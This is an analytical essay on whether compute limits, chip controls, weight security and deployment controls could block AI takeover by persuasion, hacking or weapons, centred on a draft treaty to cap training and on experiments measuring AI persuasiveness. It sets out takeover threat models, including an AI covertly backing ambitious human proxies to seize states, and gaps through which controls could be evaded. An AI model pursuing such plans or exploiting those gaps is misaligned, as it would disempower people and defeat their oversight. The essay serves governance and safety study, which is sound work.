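# Compute, model-weight and deployment controls as a defense against every AI takeover route

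## Takeover routes and the controls meant to block them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain so much power that people permanently lose control of their own future. Researchers have described several routes to it. An AI might change what people believe and do until they hand it power (the persuasion route), break into the computer systems that societies run on (the cyber route), or bring about an attack with biological, chemical or military weapons (the weapons route). Each route seems to need a highly capable AI model, and such models need large amounts of specialized hardware. Some researchers and governments therefore look for protection in upstream controls, which are measures that govern how models are built, stored or released, before any harm occurs.

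Definitions of AI takeover differ slightly. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, used "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. The philosophical paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the catastrophe as humanity losing control over its future, which disenfranchises everyone at once. Policy documents tend to use the term "loss of control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it both to people passively ceding control and to AI systems actively undermining it. Takeover by persuasion involves both, because people willingly cede control after an AI has worked to talk them into handing over their decisions.

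### What each route requires

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists three conditions that must be met for an AI system to escape human control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must be inclined to use that ability harmfully, and it must be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. The relevant abilities include planning and acting with tools, deceiving people, inferring what they believe, persuading them, evading oversight, and copying itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. Takeover routes rely on these abilities to different degrees, and they differ even more in what they require from the outside world.

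On the persuasion route, the AI has to work out what a person believes and wants, find words that move that person, and keep to a plan across many conversations. It also needs an audience, which is the expensive part for most would-be persuaders. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing content often costs more than producing it. A popular chatbot already has an audience because its users open the conversation themselves, and almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when their assessment came out in February 2026. The model must keep running for the weeks or months it takes to build trust, but the operator ordinarily pays for that as part of the service. The AI needs no physical materials of its own, but everything it gains, whether money, votes or military orders, comes through people who act for it.

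A cyberattacker surveys possible targets, finds a weakness in one, writes code to exploit it, gets in, keeps access, and only then steals or destroys something. An AI trying to take over through cyberattacks has to complete these steps in enough places to gain lasting power. It needs skill with software, a network connection, tools for running commands, and enough uninterrupted running time to keep track of a long operation and recover from its mistakes. It uses other people's computers, some of which might also hold copies of the AI.

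AI can greatly reduce the human work needed for a cyber intrusion. Bengio and colleagues report that in November 2025 one AI developer found that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Their assessment also describes experimental malware that relied on an AI service running on someone else's hardware, so the provider could disrupt it by suspending the attacker's account. Building the model into the malware would have removed that weakness, but models were too large for this at the time.

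The weapons route involves the most physical work. To make a biological weapon, someone must choose or design an agent, obtain starting material and equipment, produce the agent, and release it. An AI can help with design and with laboratory problems, but AI-generated designs often fail, and only physical tests show which ones work. Most of the time is spent in the laboratory, and people must do most of the work. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and some materials are regulated. Experts disagree about how hard these barriers are to overcome. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire only through practice, as a barrier. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

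One takeover route can also help an AI with another. Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND, writing in Scientific American, listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems such as those that launch nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to keep running without human support. By this account, an AI that used weapons would also need persuasion. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI with control over a population could have some of those people make the weapons. The reply assumes the hardest step, which is gaining that control. Still, if an AI can persuade people to do the physical work that other routes require, weak defenses against persuasion also weaken the defenses against those routes.

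### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The main training run, or pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Engineers measure a run by the total number of arithmetic steps it performs, called floating point operations, or FLOP. "Compute" usually means this computing power and the hardware that supplies it.

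Developers pay for these runs because more compute has reliably brought better models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

After the main training run comes post-training, in which developers shape the model's behavior, for instance by training it on examples of a particular task or by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Post-training usually takes much less compute than the main run, but it can change a model's behavior considerably, including for the worse. Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, is a shortcut that some researchers have made work with as few as 1,000 examples.

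Inference means running a finished model to produce output. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. A frontier training run (one for the most advanced models) uses thousands or tens of thousands. But popular models run in many copies to serve many users, and together these copies take up most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. Models that reason at length before answering need more compute per answer than earlier models did.

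Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, and after that nobody can recall it.

### Four places to intervene

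Limits on training act earliest in this life cycle. They forbid or restrict runs above a certain size to prevent dangerous models from being created, and one draft treaty would apply them worldwide. Chip controls, such as export bans, licenses or registers, affect both training and inference. They can also be more selective than a ban. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues discuss exporting chips that can exchange data at high speed with only a small number of others. A buyer could use these chips for modest workloads but could not link the thousands needed for a frontier training run. No such chips existed when they wrote the paper.

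Weight security matters once training produces a model worth stealing. It protects the weights from hackers and disloyal insiders, who could otherwise run the model without its safeguards. Deployment control comes last and restricts who may use the model and for what, by vetting users, filtering prompts and responses, suspending accounts or, at the extreme, withdrawing the model.

In most industries, regulation focuses on how the product is used. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI, but think they would be inadequate on their own against the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators would find it extremely hard to locate every computer hosting one. The effects can also spread far beyond the place of use, as when a model designs a pathogen and the design then circulates. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for regulating AI development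 as well, and for using compute to do it.

Compute governance uses rules about chips, data centers and training runs to steer or limit AI. On one account, it relies on four properties of the hardware, including that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip often used as a unit for counting AI hardware, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or decline to rent it out. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict; in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections,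 while nobody has a comparable measure of researchers' talent.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. As of 2024, TSMC alone made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. A government with influence over one of these firms can affect who builds AI anywhere.

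Sastry and colleagues, who say that compute governance is only part of AI governance, also rated the trained model. It scores high on concentration of supply, medium on excludability, and low on detectability and quantifiability. Model weights are therefore harder to govern than the chips used to produce them.

### The general-defense argument

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, groups persuasion, cyber-offense and weapons development together as dangerous capabilities of AI systems. If one model can have all of them, it is natural to want one defense against all of them. The argument for upstream controls as that defense goes as follows:

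1. Every route to takeover needs a sufficiently capable model.
2. Such a model needs scarce inputs, above all large numbers of advanced chips.
3. Governments, alone or together, can control those inputs.
4. Therefore governments can block every route by controlling the inputs.

These controls are attractive largely because nobody has to guess the takeover route in advance. A filter that catches questions about pathogens doesn't stop an AI from winning a general's support, but preventing a model from being trained prevents it from doing either kind of harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a similar position. It finds the risk of catastrophe acceptable in only one of the scenarios it compares, in which the world builds an "off switch" for dangerous AI activity and then halts that activity.

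The second premise is flawed because it conflates the resources needed to make a model with those needed to use it. Once a model is in service, the developer has already used the resources needed to make it. To persuade someone, the model then needs a share of a few dozen chips, a connection, and a person willing to talk, so there is no shipment to intercept or laboratory to inspect.

The objection applies to hacking and weapons as well as persuasion, since a model already in service can help with all three. The routes differ in what still has to happen after the model answers. Defenders can patch a software weakness that an AI has found, and a supplier can refuse an order for DNA. Persuasion has no similar step where someone can intervene, and the available protections are weak. Bengio and colleagues found that labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation,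 and that people who know AI well are just as easily deceived as others.

The objection only partly defeats the general-defense argument. One conversation takes little compute, but conversations with a whole nation take a lot. A model in heavy demand runs on thousands of chips in data centers, which authorities can find and shut down. The objection also requires that some model already in use, or one trained with too little compute to fall under the limits, be skilled enough to gain power by talking. If a takeover by persuasion required an extraordinarily skilled model that nobody had yet built, limits on training could still prevent it.

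### Power through human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay published online, argues that an AI seeking power could pick out ambitious people, help them rise, and leave them to take over a state, as Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did. The AI would not have to win over a population itself. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, and an AI behind such a ruler could use that power to build whatever it needed to manage without people. Because luck played some part in how such rulers rose, the AI would back several proxies, wait for a crisis, and give more support to those who got ahead.

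As evidence that recruits exist, the essay cites people with what some call AI psychosis, who have acted in the interest of a chatbot's persona, sometimes wrecking their own lives. It describes the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets, because their models write code that runs nearly everywhere and talk to a huge number of people.

In the debate that led to the essay, the opponent argued that power is something like an efficient market, in which rivals respond to one another's moves. A computer can be hacked in a moment, but people notice strange events, adapt to them and push back. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory, because people hear competing views and being wrong has worse consequences for them. One commenter on the essay adds that persuading others has affected human reproductive success for a very long time,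 so evolution may have honed that skill in a way it never honed mathematics. This would make superhuman persuasion slower to arrive.

The dictators are weaker evidence than the essay suggests, because they are a handful of successes and, by the essay's own account, most people with such ambitions fail. Using several proxies improves the odds, but each added proxy might reveal the plan. The plan requires only modest persuasive skill, but it also requires a great deal of judgment about people, years of patience, and concealment from rivals who are looking for exactly this. The strategist in the essay is a superintelligence, and limits on training might still prevent one from being developed, even if they came too late to prevent a merely persuasive chatbot.

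Anyone seizing power has so far needed human supporters, who could refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI could do the supporters' work instead, which would weaken social resistance. A proxy with that help would have far fewer people to win over but would need far more compute, since Forethought's extreme case gives one person millions of superintelligent AI systems. The late stages of such a rise would depend on data centers that others could in principle switch off, unless the proxy controlled them by then. The early stages, when an AI is only advising and encouraging a few promising people, need hardly any hardware.

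A control's value against the persuasion route depends on the stage at which it acts. It might stop anyone from making the model, keep the weights of an existing model from spreading to others who would run them, keep the model from reaching people, or stop it from continuing to talk to people who already use it every day.

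## A draft treaty to limit AI training worldwide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty, with commentary, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI. Its fifteen articles would limit AI training worldwide to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. This is the strongest form of the general-defense argument because the draft also tries to close the loopholes that would undo a simpler ban: countries that don't join, undeclared chips, further training of existing models, and algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.

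### What the treaty would ban

The treaty's central rule would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. A separate limit would cover post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Without that limit, a developer could put another 10^24 FLOP into a model that had already been trained with more than 10^24.

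| Compute used | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | About 1 week |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | More than 1 week |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | More than 10 weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | More than 2 years |

The last column matters because 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, are the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site. An H100 working at half its peak speed, in a low-precision number format, performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred times as long to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold quite easily, but crossing the upper one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so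 the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

The ban's threshold would be lower than the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

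The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of them. Owners could keep their chips, and big data centers could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. The United States and China would run the scheme through an executive council, initially as its only members. A technical body under the council could adjust the thresholds as AI changed.

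### How inspectors would check

A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behavior.

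Inspectors would also need to detect undeclared training runs. At monitored sites, they could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow network cables could run models but not train them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

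Smaller clusters are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their schedule allows one day to start monitoring the largest clusters and two years to register the smallest ones covered. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The treaty would supplement satellites and sales records with whistleblowers, who could claim asylum, and challenge inspections. Inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

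However, a challenge inspection would need the whole council's consent, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving them full access to the technical body's information. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could also act alone. It would normally start with sanctions, and could sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort.

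The technology for less intrusive checks is immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaty inspectors most need are the furthest from ready. These include on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off switches. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four more years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Physical inspection is ready now, which is why the MIRI draft relies on it heavily at first.

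### Why it would cover all three routes

If the treaty worked, it would protect against persuasion, hacking and weapons, but only from large models not yet built. It limits the amount of training, regardless of what the developer wants the model for or what the model would go on to do.

The treaty defines superintelligence equally broadly, as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity by any means. This leaves out an AI that could gain lasting control over people but could not destroy them. The gap has little practical effect, because the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

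Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect both hacking and social manipulation to appear first in the highest-performing general-purpose models, which only a few developers can afford to train. If persuasive skill does depend on training at that scale, a cap would prevent developers who obeyed it from building the most persuasive models.

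The cap covers the weapons route less well, because some tools for biological design need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. The treaty also encourages specialized research such as drug discovery. A protein model could help a person or a general-purpose AI that sought power, though it would not seek power by itself.

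### What it would leave in place

The treaty would let anyone keep running models that existed when it took effect, including those behind ChatGPT and similar services. Scher and colleagues present this as a benefit and a reason for countries to join. They also see no alternative for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them and governments could feasibly prevent only large-scale retraining.

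Small clusters would have even more freedom. Their owners could run an existing model around the clock without an inspector present. They could also spend about a week retraining it without reporting this, for example to make it better at winning people's trust. The draft's definition of controlled training methods doesn't cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues recognize that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for this.

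They also acknowledge that inference is harder to police than training, because it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They write that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would need to control inference as well, with more invasive measures.

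*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, describes two approaches to inspection. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. The choice matters a great deal if an AI tries to take over through persuasion. Work on a pathogen is easier to recognize than manipulation because it involves technical material that few honest users need. A chatbot that spends months gaining someone's trust produces ordinary conversation about that person's job, family or politics, and no single exchange has to look suspicious. A list of approved models would give better protection, provided someone tested each model for manipulation before approving it.

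The draft barely mentions persuasion. An opening survey of risks mentions the use of AI for propaganda, and a later passage suggests that superintelligence might bring "novel methods of psychological manipulation." None of the fifteen articles addresses either. The technical body could test models for dangerous abilities, but only models produced by training declared under the treaty, so it could not demand a test of an existing chatbot unless the owner retrained it.

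The appendices on early steps cover the other routes more fully. They propose that the United States and China set standards for testing open-weight models for biological and similar risks. They also propose a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including election systems. That promise would not cover an AI that changed voters' minds without attacking those systems.

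These omissions make sense if only a superintelligence could take over, since a ban on large training runs could keep anyone from building one. The treaty offers much less protection if a model that is already deployed, perhaps after cheap retraining, could gain power by talking to people.

### Cheaper training and the limits on research

A fixed limit would also weaken as training became more efficient. Pilz and colleagues explain this with compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. Efficiency rises when chips become cheaper and when better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

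Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also improves the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders can reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect). Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers, then spread to smaller companies and eventually to individuals.

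The MIRI limits apply to operations rather than spending, so cheaper chips would not permit larger training runs, though they would make a secret cluster more affordable. Better algorithms would weaken the limits directly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after *t* years a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 3^*t* × 10^24 FLOP today. A model that now needs 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would fit under it in a little over four years. The largest cluster that was safe to leave unmonitored would shrink just as fast, until ordinary home computers became a concern.

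The decline may be much faster. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, the same hundredfold gap would close in under 14 months.

A cap would also change who benefits from these gains. Without one, the largest developers can stay ahead, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could use their stronger models to defend everyone else. A cap would prevent them from gaining a lead through larger training runs. They would keep the large models they trained before the treaty, but that advantage would shrink as smaller runs caught up.

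Using AI to defend people against persuasion is awkward in any case. Pilz and colleagues point out that it may require monitoring private communications.

Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Their treaty would prohibit or closely supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. They worry about sudden drops in the compute needed for training as well as the yearly trend. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and chip limits would do little against it. Pilz and colleagues also conclude that overseeing compute may not be enough if dangerous abilities become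 cheap, and suggest that governments prepare for moratoria on particular areas of research.

A research ban is harder to verify than a stock of chips. To verify one, the drafters rely on the small number of people involved. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the MIRI draft as its example, notes two facts that help inspectors: researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would make interviews with human researchers less informative.

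The research limits would probably allow work on persuasion. The treaty encourages research on specific applications as long as it does not advance general abilities, and making a sales or health chatbot more convincing could easily qualify.

Governments could instead lower the threshold as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes this for its compute cap. An expert panel would regularly revise the cap, using tests that show when a model has reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. The MIRI draft also allows changes to its thresholds. But each reduction would require inspectors to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

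### A higher cap that includes inference

Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Four specify thresholds, with bans starting between MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and 10^27 FLOP. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also covers inference. It proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs.

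The speed limit would do little against persuasion. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, and a chatbot talking to one person would use far less computing power. Aguirre mainly aims to stop an AI from rapidly improving itself into a superintelligence.

Aguirre concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. He therefore adds licensing, and strict liability for companies that create or operate systems combining high capability, autonomy and generality. Unlike the MIRI draft, this liability could give a company a reason to withdraw a manipulative chatbot already in service.

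### Costs and politics

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea." Governments could also abuse their power to supervise data centers and track researchers. They think the current race carries a greater risk of abuse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

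The political obstacles are larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, so both countries would have to join. In mid-2025 neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they wrote in the abstract that the political will still did not exist.

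The two governments later agreed, in September 2026, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that China's own record of the meeting gives little more detail. The post also describes an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal that warned AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.

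An agreement on guardrails would fall far short of a halt. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged in September that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. China could raise this objection to the MIRI treaty, which would hold both countries to the same training limits but let the leading country keep its better models.

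A treaty might also be hard to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between two rivals who can cheat in secret and must pay to monitor each other. Cooperation holds while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the pause. As the supply of compute grows, a cheater can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the MIRI draft could slow the growth of compute by limiting chip production. Still, both are far short of the decades that a halt might need, according to the draft.

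Delay would also leave more models running, because the treaty exempts every model trained before it takes effect, including any that are better at persuasion than the models of 2025. The later governments signed the treaty, the more they would need the inference controls it omits.

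## Experiments on training compute and persuasiveness

The MIRI treaty would limit how much compute goes into new models. Whether that would make AI less persuasive depends on how much of a model's persuasive skill comes from training compute. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with UK adults that examined this. Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly, and changes in post-training could matter more.

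### How the researchers measured persuasion

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and several other universities, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one.

Each participant rated a political statement, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The rating combined three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then had a text conversation with an AI model and answered the same three questions again. Participants could leave after two turns and had at most ten. They stayed for seven turns on average, or nine minutes, although they earned nothing extra for staying longer. The researchers instructed each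 model to win support for the statement without telling the participant that this was its goal. They tested 19 models and 707 statements.

Members of the control group mostly chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical, such as cats or dogs. A model's persuasive effect is its group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 8pp means that average agreement ended up 8 points higher on the scale than the control group's, not that 8 percent of people changed sides.

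In the first experiment, the researchers also contacted participants a month later. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had moved opinion by 8.8 percentage points in one set of conversations and 9.0 in another. After a month, 3.2 and 3.8 points remained, or 36 and 42 percent of the original effects.

Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation moved people 2.9pp more than the message did. A month later, this advantage had nearly disappeared, while the message still had an effect of 3.0pp. An AI that talked to someone every day could presumably renew the effect, but the researchers tested only one conversation per topic.

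### Larger models persuade somewhat better

A commercial model may be persuasive because of its size or because of its post-training. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open-weight models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families the same post-training on 100,000 everyday conversations. They also tested models as developers had released them, each with its own undisclosed post-training.

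Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in persuasive effect (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among models with identical post-training, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The developers' own versions showed no reliable trend, with an estimated increase of 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85).

As a formula, if a model trained with compute *C*₀ has an effect of *E*₀, the pooled trend predicts that a model trained with compute *C* will have an effect of

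*E* = *E*₀ + 1.59 × log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀).

Each additional point of persuasiveness requires about 4.3 times as much compute as the one before. The trend may flatten. Among the models with identical post-training, a flexible curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP, rounded) | Experiment | Effect |
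|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7 × 10^21 | First | 1.2pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | First | 5.2pp |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | First | 8.0pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | First | 8.7pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 × 10^25 | First | 8.4pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 × 10^25 | Third | 8.6pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 4 × 10^25 | Third | 11.8pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | Third | 10.5pp |
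| Grok-3 | 5 × 10^26 | Third | 9.1pp |

The letter B after a model's name stands for billions of weights. Compute figures for the OpenAI models and xAI's Grok-3 are outside estimates, because the developers keep the real figures secret.

Much of the trend comes from the smallest models. The smallest one hardly changed people's views, and over 10 percent of the people who talked to it quit before the final questions, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4o. Among the largest models, persuasiveness no longer rises consistently with size. Grok-3 probably took twelve times as much compute to train as GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive.

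Members of the same team had previously found an even weaker link for one-way messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 720 messages from 24 models to 25,982 people. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both reliably has little room to improve. The finding, published in a journal as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, applies only to people who read a single text once. In a conversation, the model also has to answer objections as they come up, which may be why size helped more in the later experiments.

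### What post-training and instructions can add

The two versions of GPT-4o show how much a developer can change a model's persuasiveness without a larger training run. Outside estimates put their training compute at the same level, but people who talked to the March 2025 version ended up 3.50pp further along the scale than those who talked to the August 2024 version. The pooled trend predicts smaller gains from training a frontier model with more compute, 1.59pp for ten times as much and 3.19pp for a hundred times as much.

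AISI's own account of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, emphasizes that the gap between the two versions is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. This is true of the 3.50pp figure, which includes conversations where the researchers had added a persuasion aid to both versions. Without the aid, the gap was 3.15pp, about equal to the predicted gain. Either way, seven months of adjustments by OpenAI increased persuasiveness about as much as a hundred times more compute would be expected to.

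Nobody outside OpenAI knows what those adjustments were or how much compute they took, so it is unclear whether the MIRI treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would have stopped them.

Instructions can change how persuasive a model is without any further training. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points on average, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Storytelling made no difference compared with the simple instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both worked worse. Giving the model information about the individual, such as age, party and reasons for the initial view, added only 0.4 points.

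When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

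The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, tuning and personal information would have an effect of 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

### A training cap in numbers

Combining the trend found by Hackenburg and colleagues with the MIRI treaty's limit gives a rough estimate of how the limit would affect persuasion. They did not make this calculation themselves, and it assumes that the average trend applies to the model in question.

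GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 38 times the limit of 10^24. The limit is therefore 1.58 tenfold steps below GPT-4o (log₁₀(38) = 1.58). At 1.59pp per step, the predicted loss in persuasive effect is about 2.5pp. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of about 8.6pp, so a model trained at the limit would have an effect of about 6pp, roughly 70 percent as much.

The predicted loss ranges from 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points because the trend is uncertain. In one place, the study's supplement gives a much higher estimate of GPT-4o's training compute, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would raise the predicted loss to 3.5 percentage points.

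The result can be checked against Llama 3.1 8B, which took an estimated 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and so is already under the limit. It shifted people's views by 5.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 5.9 in the second.

A loss of 2.5 percentage points is about as large as the gain from telling a model to use facts. An AI trying to shift a whole population slightly could also make up for the loss by holding about 40 percent more conversations, which the treaty doesn't limit. Using a weaker model is probably a greater handicap in hacking and weapons work, because a long intrusion or a laboratory procedure can fail at a single step that the model can't manage. A cap might therefore limit AI hacking more than AI persuasion, although these experiments measured only persuasion.

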